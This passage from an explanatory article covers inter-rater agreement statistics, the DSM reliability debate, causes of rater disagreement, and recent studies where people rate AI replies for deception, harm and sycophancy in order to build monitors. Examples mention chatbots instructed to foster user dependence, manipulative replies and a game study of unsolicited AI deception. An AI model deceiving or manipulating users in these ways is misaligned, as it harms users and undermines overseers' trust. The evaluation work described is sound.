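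AC1 is still useful as a second measure. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which it often varied less from sample to sample than kappa did. The paper also cites Vach and Gerke's warning that AC1 rests on a different model and is not a corrected estimate of the quantity kappa estimates. Guggenmoos-Holzmann (1996), in *The Meaning of Kappa*, argues that choosing well among these measures requires considering the setting in which the ratings were made.

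The choice of agreement statistic can change which concept appears to need work. *Navigating the Spectrum* compares an AI system's findings on chest x-rays with radiologists'. Fractures had the lowest kappa, at 0.39, but pneumonia had the lowest AC1 and the lowest prevalence-adjusted score. The paper objects that the prevalence-adjusted score is calculated as if each condition were present in half of the patients, which is untrue of most diseases.

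Comparing kappa values from different samples can be misleading. If a developer rewrites the definition of manipulation and tests the new version on a sample with fewer manipulative replies, kappa may fall even though the definition is clearer. The developer should test both versions on the same replies, with different raters for each version so that nobody remembers an earlier answer.

### More raters, missing ratings and graded labels

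Cohen's kappa, the version used so far, compares two raters. Fleiss' kappa extends it to any fixed number of ratings per case by calculating the share of rater pairs that agree. Labelling projects often don't have a fixed number, because one reply may have three ratings and the next five.

Krippendorff's alpha can handle unequal numbers of ratings. It starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

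Observed disagreement is the average difference between two ratings of the same case. Expected disagreement is the average difference between two ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset. For yes-or-no labels, a difference is either 0 or 1. For a scale from 1 to 5, the researcher can weight a gap between 1 and 5 more heavily than one between 3 and 4.

With two raters and yes-or-no labels, alpha is almost the same as kappa. Alpha is 0.80 in Table A and 0.45 in Table B, so it doesn't solve the base-rate problem. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, kappa for each pair of judges, and raw agreement because safety labels are often heavily skewed towards one answer.

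*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) tests whether a language model can stand in for a human rater by adding the model to the pool and recalculating alpha. This works best with a small pool. If nine people and one model rate every case, only nine of the 45 possible pairs include the model, so a model that rates differently from the people would barely change alpha. A stricter test is to compare the model's average agreement with each person to the people's agreement with one another.

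*Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) introduced a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Researchers can also use it when two raters assign graded labels. Suppose two raters grade 100 replies as not manipulative, mildly manipulative or severely manipulative. Each rater gives these grades to 61, 27 and 12 replies, respectively. They agree on 74 replies, differ by one grade on 24 and differ by two grades on 2. Ordinary kappa counts all disagreements equally and comes to 0.52. Linear weights count a one-grade difference half as much as a two-grade difference, which gives 0.59. Quadratic weights count it a quarter as much, which gives 0.67.

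All three numbers describe the same ratings, so a report that gives only "weighted kappa" is incomplete. Quadratic weights can produce a high score even when raters seldom choose the same grade. We ights also don't fix the base-rate problem. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which extracts legal reasoning from court judgments, notes that when one grade dominates, small changes in the ratings can shift weighted kappa a lot and even make it negative.

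A monitor with a cut-off needs a simpler calculation, because each reply is either flagged or not. Suppose that in the example above both raters call the same 9 replies severe, and each also calls 3 replies severe that the other does not. For a monitor that flags only severe replies, kappa is 0.72. If the monitor also flags mild ones, and the raters agree on flagging 28 replies and passing 50, kappa is 0.54, a difference that weighted kappa can't show.

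| Ratings | Suitable measure | Also report |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters, yes or no | Cohen's kappa | Base rate, each rater's share of yes answers, positive agreement |
| Same number of ratings on every case | Fleiss' kappa | Base rate, positive agreement |
| Missing ratings or uneven numbers | Krippendorff's alpha | Number of ratings per case |
| Two raters, graded labels | Weighted kappa | The weights, exact agreement, kappa at any cut-off |
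| One answer dominates | Kappa, with AC1 as a second measure | Positive and negative agreement |

### How certain is the number?

Each of these scores is an estimate from a sample of 100 replies, and another 100 would give a different score. A 95% confidence interval is calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. The standard large-sample formula gives an interval of 0.68 to 0.92 for Table A and 0.16 to 0.73 for Table B. Table B's interval is wider because its kappa depends heavily on the few replies that either rater called manipulative. Estimating kappa to within 0.1 either way would take about 140 replies like those in Table A, or about 830 like those in Table B.

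When no formula exists, researchers can use the bootstrap. They draw cases at random from their sample, putting each one back before the next draw, until they have a new sample of the original size. They then recalculate the score, repeat the process thousands of times and see how much the score varies. Moons and Vandervieren tried this on a small example in which three teachers marked six students' answers. Their version of kappa was 0.69, which counts as "substantial" on a popular scale. With 95% confidence, they could call the agreement only "fair", a label that starts at 0.21 on that scale.

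Cicchetti and Fleiss found in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa* that applying weighted kappa validly requires a minimum of 20 to 100 cases, depending on the length of the scale. Even with 100 cases, the value of kappa can still be very uncertain, as Table B shows.

### The dispute over thresholds, 1974 to 2013

In the 1970s, psychiatrists began judging whether kappa values were good or poor. Spitzer and Fleiss (1974), in *A Re-analysis of the Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis*, wrote that "assuredly an unreliable system must be invalid", and used kappa to re-examine six earlier studies. Kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, with an average of 0.52. Spitzer and Fleiss called reliability "only satisfactory" for three categories, "no better than fair" for psychosis and schizophrenia, and poor for the rest.

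They did not say which kappas each description covered. Kirk and Kutchins matched the descriptions to the kappas and found that the ranges overlapped. "Only satisfactory" covered values from about 0.6 to 0.9, "no better than fair" about 0.3 to 0.7, and "poor" about 0.1 to 0.6. A kappa of 0.60 could therefore have received any of the three. Rachel Cooper, in *How Reliable is the DSM-5?* (2014), reads the paper as treating only values above 0.7 as satisfactory, and points out that it cites nothing to support this threshold.

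Spitzer went on to lead the work on DSM-III, published in 1980, which kept a kappa of 0.7 or more as the standard for good agreement. The manual described reliability for most classes of adult disorder as "quite good", partly because diagnoses counted as agreeing if they fell in the same broad class. Kirk and Kutchins note that if one clinician diagnosed paranoid personality disorder and another narcissistic personality disorder, the trial recorded perfect agreement, because both are personality disorders.

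Statisticians meanwhile published their own scales. In the best known, from 1977, Landis and Koch call values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Cooper lists two others, which use different labels. A kappa of 0.65 is "substantial" to Landis and Koch, "good" to Altman, and "fair to good" to Fleiss, Levin and Paik, but falls short of good agreement by the DSM-III standard.

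*Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch admitted their divisions were arbitrary, though they recommended them as a guide. Moons and Vandervieren count more than 92,000 citations of the scale and find no evidence for it beyond its inventors' experience. Researchers have also applied the scale to AC1, although it was meant for kappa. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for the same diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder, and uses the scale to call the first "moderate" and the second "substantial". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against this because AC1 and kappa are not comparable.

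The argument became public in January 2012, when Kraemer and other members of the DSM-5 task force said what they expected from their field trials before the results were out. They called a kappa above 0.8 almost miraculous, 0.6 to 0.8 a cause for celebration, 0.4 to 0.6 a realistic goal, and 0.2 to 0.4 acceptable. They argued mainly that the rest of medicine does no better. According to Psychiatric News' *DSM-5 Emphasizes Diagnostic Reliability* (2012), they cited repeat examinations with kappas of 0.36 to 0.60 for anaemia judged from the inner eyelid and 0.07 to 0.26 for findings from pelvic examinations. Kraemer told the magazine that a rare diagnosis is a weak signal, which even moderate noise can overwhelm.

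Critics accused the task force of lowering its standard to suit disappointing results. Psychiatric Times' *A Response to "How Reliable Is Reliable Enough?"* (2012) said that "acceptable" had previously meant a kappa of at least 0.6, and that psychiatrists had derided the personality disorders in DSM-III for reaching only 0.54. It also criticized the task force for dropping a planned second round of trials, in which the least reliable criteria could have been rewritten and retested.

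The *Response* described a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4 as barely better than chance, but that understates the agreement when a diagnosis is rare. If 5% of patients receive a diagnosis and kappa is 0.2, a patient who gets it from one clinician has a 24% chance of getting it from a second, compared with 4% for a patient who did not get it from the first. The first diagnosis is therefore informative. But about three-quarters of the patients who receive it would not get it again from a second clinician, and few people would accept that as grounds for risky treatment.

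Spitzer, Williams and Endicott criticized the comparison with medicine in their letter to the journal. They argued that a few studies with low kappas do not set a standard for a whole profession, and pointed out that the researchers behind one of those studies, on children's skin infections, had called their own kappas of 0.39 to 0.43 poor. Spitzer and colleagues wanted kappas at least as high as the 0.66 from the DSM-III trials.

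The DSM-5 team replied that Fleiss had set the older standards before 1979, when researchers had little experience with kappa. They wrote that a standard should reflect the reliability of diagnoses that have proved useful in practice, and they defended values between 0.2 and 0.4 only for rare disorders. They also argued that making a diagnosis more valid might slightly reduce its reliability. When the results appeared in 2013, Regier and colleagues concluded that most of the adequately tested diagnoses had "good to very good reliability", on a scale where "good" began at 0.4.

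Neither side had a sound basis for the kappa values it considered acceptable. The DSM-5 team could show that low kappas are common in medicine, but common practice may still harm patients. Spitzer had evidence that higher values were achievable, at least in his own trials, but he had never explained why the cutoff should be 0.7.

### A professional problem turned into a technical one

In *The Selling of DSM* (1992), Kirk and Kutchins give a political explanation for kappa's success. In the 1960s and 1970s, critics such as Thomas Szasz questioned whether mental illness was a medical concept, and gay activists challenged the listing of homosexuality as a disorder. These critics mostly attacked validity. Reliability was easier to understand and seemed easier to fix, and Kirk and Kutchins argue that the new statistic helped turn psychiatry's trouble with classification into a technical problem.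 They add that nobody explicitly set a standard for what would count as solving it.

Kirk and Kutchins's best evidence is the way researchers described their results. In 1974, when Spitzer and Fleiss were promoting explicit criteria as a remedy, they called an average kappa of 0.52 a serious failing. Kirk and Kutchins point out that they could instead have stressed that clinicians agreed more often than chance would predict in every category of every study. The DSM-III results were uneven, and its developers could have called them promising or no worse than before. Instead they announced a great improvement, although no study had compared the new manual directly with the old one.

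Cooper, drawing on their history, adds that the use of kappa excluded people from the discussion. Few people have an opinion on whether 0.6 is an acceptable kappa, though anyone can have one on whether a patient diagnosed with schizophrenia should have only a 50% chance of getting the same diagnosis from a second doctor.

This is a fairer criticism of how psychiatrists presented kappa than of kappa itself. Kirk and Kutchins used kappa to show that reliability had improved much less than the developers claimed. That would have been harder to show with raw percentages, because the clinics had different mixes of patients. Translating kappa back into plain terms would address Cooper's complaint. For Table B, a company can report that when one reviewer calls a reply manipulative, a second agrees half the time. Its managers and users can then judge whether that is good enough.

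### Setting a threshold from the cost of errors

Cooper argues that the required level of agreement should depend on how people use the label. A marriage counsellor who gives every client the same talking therapy does little harm by writing "depression" on an insurance form where a colleague would have written "anxiety". A researcher whose study depends on every participant having the same disorder needs much higher agreement. Cooper suggests routine second or third opinions where unreliable labels could do harm and cannot be made more reliable.

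The same reasoning can produce a number. Suppose a company must decide whether one reviewer's label is enough or whether each reply needs two reviewers, with a panel to settle their disagreements. About 10% of replies get a yes, as in Table B. If both reviewers say yes equally often, the share of replies on which they split is:

2 × base rate × (1 − base rate) × (1 − kappa)

If two raters each apply a label to 10% of replies, the share they disagree on is 0.18 × (1 − kappa). At a kappa of 0.44, they disagree on about 10% of replies.

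Suppose the panel's decisions are correct, it finds manipulation in half of the disputed replies, and the reviewers are right whenever they agree. A single reviewer then gets half of the 100 disputed replies wrong, missing 25 manipulative replies and flagging 25 harmless ones. If a miss costs $50 and a false alarm $2, these errors cost $1,300. A second reviewer at $0.50 a reply and a panel at $5 a dispute cost $500 each, so avoiding the errors costs $1,000 and is worthwhile.

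As kappa rises there are fewer disputes, and eventually the second reviewer costs more than the errors. The company can solve for the point at which the two are equal:

| Cost of a missed manipulative reply | Kappa above which one reviewer is enough |
|---|---|
| $10 | Any value |
| $50 | 0.65 |
| $200 | 0.94 |

In the first row, settling a dispute costs more than the error it prevents, so the company should never pay to settle one, however low kappa is. In the last row, one reviewer is enough only if agreement is close to perfect. All three rows have the same raters, replies and definition of manipulation.

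Real costs are harder to estimate than these, and the calculation leaves out mistakes that both reviewers make. Its advantage is that the company has to decide how much it thinks a missed case costs, which it can avoid doing with a table of adjectives. The company should also compare the threshold with the whole confidence interval, not just the single estimate. If a miss costs $50, the interval for Table B, from 0.16 to 0.73, includes the threshold of 0.65, so a hundred replies are too few to show that one reviewer is enough. The company should then keep the second reviewer while it collects more ratings.

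## Finding out why raters disagree

Kappa shows how much raters disagree but not why, and a remedy for one cause can be useless against another. Suppose two raters split over the chatbot that told a lonely user it could be the one place they come to. There are four likely explanations:

- One rater misread the reply or clicked the wrong button (a slip).
- Only one of them knew that the operator had told the chatbot to make users dependent (missing information).
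- One took "manipulates" to require an intention, while the other looked only at the effect on the user (a vague definition).
- Both understood the rule in the same way, but one tolerates more emotional pressure (different standards).

Collecting more ratings averages out occasional mistakes, but it won't help if raters disagree because they don't know the operator's instructions. Rewriting the rubric won't help if they disagree only because they were tired.

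### An early count of the causes

In the first part of *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (1962), the psychiatrist Aaron Beck reviewed the existing studies of diagnostic reliability and found problems with each. He proposed that researchers instead systematically vary the psychiatrists' experience, the time between interviews, the extra information available and how fine the categories are, to see how each affects agreement. In the second part (1962), Beck, Ward and colleagues had pairs of psychiatrists examine 153 patients separately. The pairs agreed on a specific diagnosis for 54% of patients, and for 81% of those about whom both psychiatrists felt certain.

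Ward, Beck and colleagues then sorted 40 of the disagreements by cause in *The Psychiatric Nomenclature* (1962). They attributed 5% to patients who presented themselves differently in the two interviews, and 32.5% to psychiatrists who asked different questions or weighed the same symptoms differently. They blamed the classification for the remaining 62.5%, because its criteria were unclear or it forced a choice between two diagnoses that both fitted.

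The psychiatrists were explaining their own disagreements, so they may have been more comfortable blaming the manual than themselves. Opinion has since shifted. According to Psychiatric Times, clinicians in a small 2007 survey blamed individual clinicians more than the classification. By then the DSM had contained explicit criteria for 27 years, which may have removed some of the old disagreements, but a survey of opinions can't show that.

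A recent study of a standardised interview produced almost the opposite of Ward's result. In *Psychometric Properties of the Diagnostic Interview for Sexual Dysfunctions in Women*, only 6% to 7% of diagnostic decisions changed between a first and a second interview. The women had given different information in 73.2% of the mismatches under DSM-5, and in 92.2% of those under ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification. This is probably because the fixed questions removed most of the other causes of disagreement, so that patients account for a larger share of a much smaller total, and not because patients have become less consistent since 1962.

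Percentages like these therefore describe one set-up, and a company can't borrow them. It has to run the tests on its own raters.

### Slips

To measure slips, a researcher gives raters some of the same cases again, after long enough for them to forget, and without marking the repeats. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, use such repeats to separate a rater's inconsistency from stable differences of opinion. They define a rater's primary label as the one the rater would give most often if they labelled the same item many times with no memory of earlier answers. Each rating has some probability p of differing from it. On a yes-or-no question, a rater's two answers differ when exactly one of them departs from the primary label, so the share of repeats on which the answer changes is:

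r = 2p(1 − p)

A researcher can observe r and solve for p:

p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Gordon and colleagues applied this to 1.8 million online comments that raters had marked as toxic or not, including about 100,000 repeated ratings. On comments where the raters split roughly 60 to 40, people changed their own answer 29.1% of the time, which gives a p of 17.6%. Slips push a split towards 50-50, because the larger group has more answers to lose. The correction reverses this:

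share of primary labels = (observed share − p) / (1 − 2p)

If six out of ten raters call a comment toxic, about 65% of raters would usually call it toxic after correcting for inconsistency in individual raters' answers. The other 35% would usually call it harmless, even if asked repeatedly.

How much disagreement remains after correcting for slips depends on the task. For web pages rated for adult content, 79.1% of the original labels matched the majority's choice, and removing slips raised this only to 79.5%, so almost all of the disagreement was stable. For news articles rated for credibility, removing slips raised the share from 49.1% to 62.6%, which suggests that slips caused about a quarter of the disagreement.

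The credibility result is less certain. That dataset had no repeats, so the researchers estimated slips by predicting each person's labels from those of people with similar habits and counting the failed predictions. When they tried both methods on the adult-content ratings, the prediction method gave a slip rate of 22.6%, while the repeats gave 5.4%. A project that wants to measure its slip rate should collect repeats.

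Even with repeated ratings, the correction is only partial. Gordon and colleagues tested it on 2,662 cases in which someone had rated the same comment at least three times, and took that person's most common answer as their true opinion. The estimated slip rate (11.2%) was close to the observed rate (10.1%). But when they corrected a sample of single ratings, the accuracy calculated from it moved only 27.4% of the way to the accuracy calculated from the raters' most common answers.

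A small team can make a rougher calculation by hand. If two raters have the same opinion of every reply and slip equally often, they will disagree with each other exactly as often as each disagrees with themselves. Any disagreement beyond that is stable. Suppose each rater changes their answer on 8% of repeats, but the two differ on 20% of replies. The share of replies on which their settled opinions differ is:

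(0.20 − 0.08) / (1 − 2 × 0.08) = 14%

This assumes that raters are equally likely to slip on every reply, but they slip more often on borderline ones. A changed answer also isn't always a mistake. Gordon and colleagues give the example of a fact checker who notices different parts of an article on different days. That person is undecided, and a project that treats the change as an error and corrects it will make the article look like a clearer case than it is.

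### Missing information

If raters disagree because they lack information, agreement should rise when they have more. In an experiment of this kind, summarised in Alpha Architect's *Psychiatric diagnoses* (2014), R. E. Kendell recorded five-minute interviews with 28 patients on admission to hospital and presented the interviews to experienced psychiatrists as videotapes, audiotapes or written transcripts. Seeing the patients seems to have added little to hearing them, which shows why a researcher should test each kind of information separately.

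The same design works for chatbot replies. The researcher randomly divides raters into three groups: one sees only the reply, the second sees the whole conversation, and the third sees the conversation and the operator's hidden instructions. If agreement is higher only in the third group, the raters needed the instructions, and the overseer will need them too.

Agreement can also rise because raters make the same mistake. Raters who see that a model was instructed to make users dependent may start calling every friendly reply manipulative. To check for this, the researcher can include harmless replies produced under the same instruction and see whether raters still judge them harmless.

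In psychiatry, much of what a clinician learns depends on the interview method. *Inter-Rater Reliability between Structured and Non-Structured Interviews Is Fair in Schizophrenia* pools studies that compared structured and non-structured interviews in patients with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. It suggests that the two methods may lead to different diagnoses because they uncover different facts, even when clinicians apply the same criteria. Rewriting the criteria would not fix disagreement that arises this way.

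### Vague definitions

The easiest test for a vague definition is to ask each rater which words in the rule they based their decision on and what they took those words to mean. If raters who disagree quote the same phrase but explain it differently, the phrase needs to be clarified. People can invent reasons after the fact, though, so a stronger test is to change the rule while keeping the raters and cases the same.

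In *The Diagnostic Interview for Sexual Dysfunctions in Women for DSM‐5 and ICD‐11*, four raters assessed 32 acted case descriptions under both diagnostic systems. They gave the wrong answer in 16.7% of decisions under DSM-5 and 8.4% under ICD-11. Excluding errors that came from the study itself, mostly from actors departing from the script, the rates are about 11% and 2%. The main source of error was a DSM-5 requirement to judge what had caused the sexual problem, which applies to only one of the ICD-11 diagnoses. A rubric for deception has a similar weakness if raters must judge why a model made a false statement as well as whether the statement was false.

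Rules can also cause disagreement by allowing only one label. Grantome, a database of research grants, summarises a study of why American doctors diagnosed childhood hyperactivity far more often than British ones. Clinicians in both countries rated 36 standard case histories under two systems, ICD-9 and DSM-III. Under ICD-9, which permitted only one main psychiatric diagnosis, the British raters in particular diagnosed much less hyperactivity. Under DSM-III, the two countries' rates were similar. A rubric that makes raters name one tactic per turn can cause the same kind of disagreement when a chatbot uses guilt and flattery together.

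The hyperactivity study also found that agreement was high enough only within specially trained research teams. Experienced clinicians without that training often disagreed, although they had the same written criteria.

A clearer rule helps only if raters apply it. In *Attitudes of mental health clinicians toward perceived inaccuracy of a schizophrenia diagnosis*, more than half of the clinicians surveyed reported assigning the diagnosis when a patient did not meet the DSM criteria. Almost half (49.7%) reported disputes over patients who did meet them. Before rewriting a definition, a company should find out whether its raters have been applying the current one.

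### Different standards

In the 1960s, American public hospitals recorded far more schizophrenia than British ones, and British hospitals recorded more manic-depressive illness. The US-UK Diagnostic Project investigated whether the patients differed or the doctors diagnosed them differently.

Kendell, Cooper and colleagues (1971) showed videotaped interviews with eight patients, three American and five English, to large audiences of American and British psychiatrists. Everyone saw the same tapes, so neither the patient nor the interviewer could explain a national difference in diagnosis. For one patient, 69% of the Americans diagnosed schizophrenia, compared with 2% of the British. Across the eight tapes, the American concept of schizophrenia was much broader than the British one. It included part of what British psychiatrists called depressive illness, and large parts of what they called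 manic illness, neurotic illness and personality disorder.

The project also compared consecutive admissions to an American state hospital and an English one, with its own staff diagnosing both groups (Cooper, Kendell and colleagues, 1969). The project's diagnoses differed less between the two groups than the hospitals' diagnoses had, but some difference between the patients remained. Gurland's summary of the project attributes the gap in national admission statistics to differing diagnostic criteria alone, but the hospital comparison supports a weaker conclusion, that criteria explained much of the gap.

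Psychiatrists' standards can differ in what they report as symptoms, as well as in where they set the cut-off for a diagnosis. In *Similarities and Differences in Patient Evaluation by U.S. and U.K. Psychiatrists*, 33 American and eight British psychiatrists evaluated the same 23 American patients, and the Americans reported almost twice as many symptoms. The British group was small, but if the result is right, the two groups differed before anyone chose a diagnosis, and a tighter list of required symptoms would not have resolved their disagreement.

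Researchers can separate these two stages by recording observations first and then having a computer apply the rule. In a World Health Organization study that began in the late 1960s, psychiatrists in nine countries rated patients on 360 items, and a computer program used fixed rules to turn the ratings into diagnoses. Distillations' *Searching for Schizophrenia* (2019) reports that the program agreed with 63% of the psychiatrists' schizophrenia diagnoses. In the other 37%, the psychiatrists and the program started from the same ratings, so the mismatch arose in the step from symptoms to diagnosis. A labelling team could have raters tick simple observations, such as a false statement or an attempt to discourage other friendships, before they give an overall verdict.

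A researcher can test whether raters have different standards by comparing which cases each one flags. Suppose Ana flags 30 of 200 replies as manipulative and Ben flags 12. If 11 of Ben's 12 are among Ana's 30, they seem to share an idea of manipulation, but Ben needs to see more of it before he flags a reply. If only four of them are, Ana and Ben are probably looking for different things, and the definition is more likely to be the problem.

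Standards can also change within one institution. *Case Identification in Psychiatric Epidemiology* cites a report that the ratio of manic-depressive to schizophrenic diagnoses at first admission to state hospitals reversed within five years. The report's author attributed this to changes in staff and policy. In another report, diagnoses changed when a ward got a new administrator. Copeland, Cooper and colleagues (1971), in *Differences in Usage of Diagnostic Labels amongst Psychiatrists in the British Isles*, used three of the project's tapes to compare psychiatrists by where they had trained. A company can compare its review teams in the same way, and can detect drift by adding a fixed set of old replies to the queue every few months.

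### When disagreement clusters

The large vignette study by Boberg and colleagues shows how much these problems persist when everybody reads the same text. Two doctors chose the same diagnosis about 55% of the time (alpha was 0.48), compared with the 13% expected by chance.

The study's design made agreement more likely. Doctors chose from 30 common diagnoses instead of more than 200. The researchers counted closely related diagnoses as the same and had written the cases to contain enough information for a diagnosis. They suggest that agreement is probably lower in ordinary practice.

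That may be too pessimistic. Di Forti, Liccione and Scarpazza (2025), in *Inter-rater reliability of psychiatric diagnosis*, pooled 93 studies and found average kappas between 0.60 and 0.73 for the main groups of disorders. The results varied between studies far more than sampling error would explain, so neither 0.48 nor 0.70 describes the reliability of psychiatric diagnosis in general. The figure from Boberg and colleagues also depends on their mix of cases, because doctors disagreed most about schizophrenia and related disorders, which four of the nine cases described.

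Those difficult cases are the most informative part of the study, because the doctors' answers fell into a few large groups:

| Intended diagnosis | Doctors who gave it | Most common alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia (case 1) | 37% | Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), 41% |
| Schizophrenia (case 2) | 43% | Personality disorder, 45% |
| Schizophrenia (case 3) | 54% | Bipolar disorder, 25% |
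| Schizotypal disorder (case 4) | 38% | Autism spectrum disorder, 21% |
| OCD (case 8) | 92% | None above 5% |

Doctors could recognise OCD when a patient had few other symptoms, but they disagreed when obsessions appeared alongside psychotic symptoms. The doctors were using ICD-10, which ranks disorders, and in these cases schizophrenia should take precedence. Boberg and colleagues think many doctors focused on the most striking symptoms and gave too little weight to the ones that should decide the diagnosis.

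Clustering matters because extra ratings don't remove it. If the shares for case 1 hold among doctors generally, OCD would be the most common answer in about two-thirds of polls of 100 doctors and about 92% of polls of 1,000. The larger poll would make people more confident in an answer that the researchers consider wrong under the ICD-10 rules.

Suppose instead that the same 37% chose schizophrenia and everyone else guessed, spreading their answers evenly over a dozen other diagnoses. Schizophrenia would almost always be the most common answer, even among only 25 doctors. Yet two doctors would agree only about 17% of the time, compared with about 31% when the answers cluster. Pooling ratings therefore fails in the case where doctors agree more. A researcher can't tell from an agreement score whether pooling will work, and has to look at which answers the raters gave.

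The clusters alone do not show why the doctors disagreed. Boberg and colleagues argue that the doctors interpreted the cases through different frameworks, which is plausible. But no doctor saw the same case twice, and nobody told the doctors to work through the official criteria. If many doctors skimmed past the sentence about psychotic symptoms, a large group would also answer OCD. A follow-up could show some doctors the case with that sentence highlighted, show others the ICD-10 ranking rule, and compare how many in each group change their answer.

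### Choosing a remedy

| Cause | Evidence for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | Raters contradict themselves nearly as often as they contradict one another | Pool several ratings, simplify the labelling page, shorten sessions |
| Missing information | Agreement rises when raters see more | Show the extra material to raters and overseers, or allow "cannot tell" |
| Vague definition | Raters explain the same words differently, and their flagged cases barely overlap | Redraft the rule, split compound questions, allow several labels |
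| Different standards | Raters are consistent, and the strict rater's flagged cases fall within the lenient rater's | Set a cut-off and teach it with examples, or record each standard separately |

Most projects will find more than one cause of disagreement. It makes sense to measure slips first, because rewording the rule can't reduce disagreement below the level that raters' own inconsistency produces. The next step is to check whether raters have enough information, since raters who are guessing at the facts will seem to disagree about the rule.

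Some disagreement is worth keeping because it may reflect differences among users. If a quarter of raters consistently regard a companion app's tearful goodbye as manipulative, after reading the whole conversation and understanding the rule, a quarter of the app's users may feel the same way, and a majority vote would hide that possibility. This inference holds only if the raters resemble the users, and Gordon and colleagues warn that they often may not. Disagreement caused by a blurred x-ray or a tired rater gives no information about the concept.

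Researchers have built models that preserve such differences. In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2022), Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran trained one network with a separate output for each rater, and it did as well as or better than networks trained on majority votes. In *Jury Learning* (2022), by Gordon, Lam and colleagues, a model predicts how each rater would label a new comment, and the developer chooses which kinds of people sit on a simulated jury. Juries that practitioners assembled changed 14% of the decisions. The 2026 simulations by Pandita, Welty and colleagues, described earlier, also track individual raters, but they do so to calculate how many ratings an evaluation needs.

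All of these methods require the project to store who gave each label. They also need many labels per person, because a model can't distinguish a strict rater from an unlucky one with only five replies. If a project has less data, it can keep the share of raters who said yes and use it as a soft label in training.

Even if the labels preserve the disagreement, the monitor must either flag the tearful goodbye or let it through, and some raters will think the choice is wrong either way. When a rule is the company's to set, such as how much flattery its chatbot may use, a manager can choose the standard and have raters apply it. The manager can then use the dissenting labels to estimate how many people are likely to object.

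## How far people agree on deception, harm and similar concepts

In published studies, agreement between raters on the concepts that overseers of AI care about ranges from perfect to almost none. Much of the older evidence comes from ratings of comments written by people, such as the toxicity ratings that Gordon and colleagues reanalysed. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have begun to measure how far raters agree when they judge what AI models write and do.

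### Six studies and their figures

In three of the studies, raters judged whether replies were deceptive, harmful or sycophantic. For *DECOR* (2026), Cai, Yeh and colleagues had two specialists in deception by language models label 600 replies from DeepSeek-R1. A reply counted as deceptive if it invented facts, left out material risks or used vague wording to hide a problem. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people judged whether each of 1,050 replies was harmful, given the prompt. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), five people rated sycophancy in 73 replies from Gemini models, using a yes-or-no verdict and a severity score from 1 to 5.

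In the other three studies, raters judged what would be appropriate. In *DelegationBench* (2026), three people read 156 scenarios and chose among four options for an AI agent, including acting, asking first and refusing. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed a dataset in which 186 doctors judged whether answers to health questions met written criteria. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot replies about mental health on eight factors.

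| Concept | Source | Raters | Items | Base rate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply is deceptive | Cai and colleagues | 2 specialists | 600 | 47% | Kappa 0.84 |
| Reply is harmful | *Separating Prompt Harmfulness* | 2 people | 1,050 | About 13% | Kappa 0.66 |
| Reply is sycophantic | *The Granularity Gap* | 5 people | 73 | 12% | Mean kappa 0.58 |
| Agent should act without checking | *DelegationBench* | 3 people | 156 | 39–49% | Alpha 0.54 |
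| Answer meets a medical criterion | Borgohain and Mariathas | 186 doctors, usually 2 per case | 29,511 | 77% | Alpha about 0.36 |
| Severity of potential harm, 1 to 5 | Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists | 360 | Not applicable | ICC 0.19 |

The 13% for harm follows from that paper's kappa and its raw agreement of 92.57%, assuming that "harmful" was the rarer label. The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and two labels drawn at random from the dataset would differ about 35.4% of the time (2 × 0.77 × 0.23), so their alpha is about 1 − 0.225/0.354, or 0.36. Part of that agreement arises only because some criteria are easier to meet than others. Among answers judged on the same criterion, the paper's variance figures imply a value below 0.3.

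Only some of these rows are comparable. Labels were fairly balanced in both *DECOR* and *DelegationBench*, so base rates don't explain the gap between 0.84 and 0.54, though the raters and material differed. The harm and sycophancy scores would probably be higher if those labels were more common. The psychiatrists' score can't be ranked against a kappa for yes-or-no labels because it is an intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies.

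### Why agreement on deception was so high in one study

The specialists in *DECOR* judged unusually clear cases. Their prompts came from a benchmark that pressures a model to mislead, and the prompts usually state the truth as well. In one, the model must write a speaker profile for someone who won no national academic awards but wants to list one. A rater can check whether the reply contains a made-up award without having to work out what is true or why anyone would misstate it.

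Agreement was lower where the purpose of a reply was less obvious. Education scenarios made up a fifth of the sample but accounted for 26 of the 49 disagreements about replies, and their kappa was 0.55. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of telling strategic vagueness from a teacher's simplification. Both omit information, so a rater has to judge the reason for the omission.

People can still disagree about some cases when they follow a written decision rule. In *Four Bridges* (2026), three people used the same rubric to classify an agent's behaviour in 24 runs of a multi-agent game. Alpha for the type of deception was 0.71, and they disagreed mainly at boundaries in the rule itself. With so few runs, the true value could be a good deal higher or lower.

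Researchers can also study deception without asking raters to judge it. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025), models playing a game chose a move and sent a message about it. A person recorded only which move each message announced, and the researchers compared the announced move with the actual one. Kappa between this person and an AI rater was 0.898. A second person checked the 846 trials (out of 12,960) on which those two differed, and agreed with the first person on 611. This method requires a record of what the model did, and a mismatch could still mean the model had lost track of its move.

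### Why "deceptive" is harder than "false"

A rater judges whether a statement is false by comparing it with the facts. Judging whether it is deceptive, in the sense Smith and colleagues use, also requires the rater to decide what the model represents as true and what the statement is meant to achieve.

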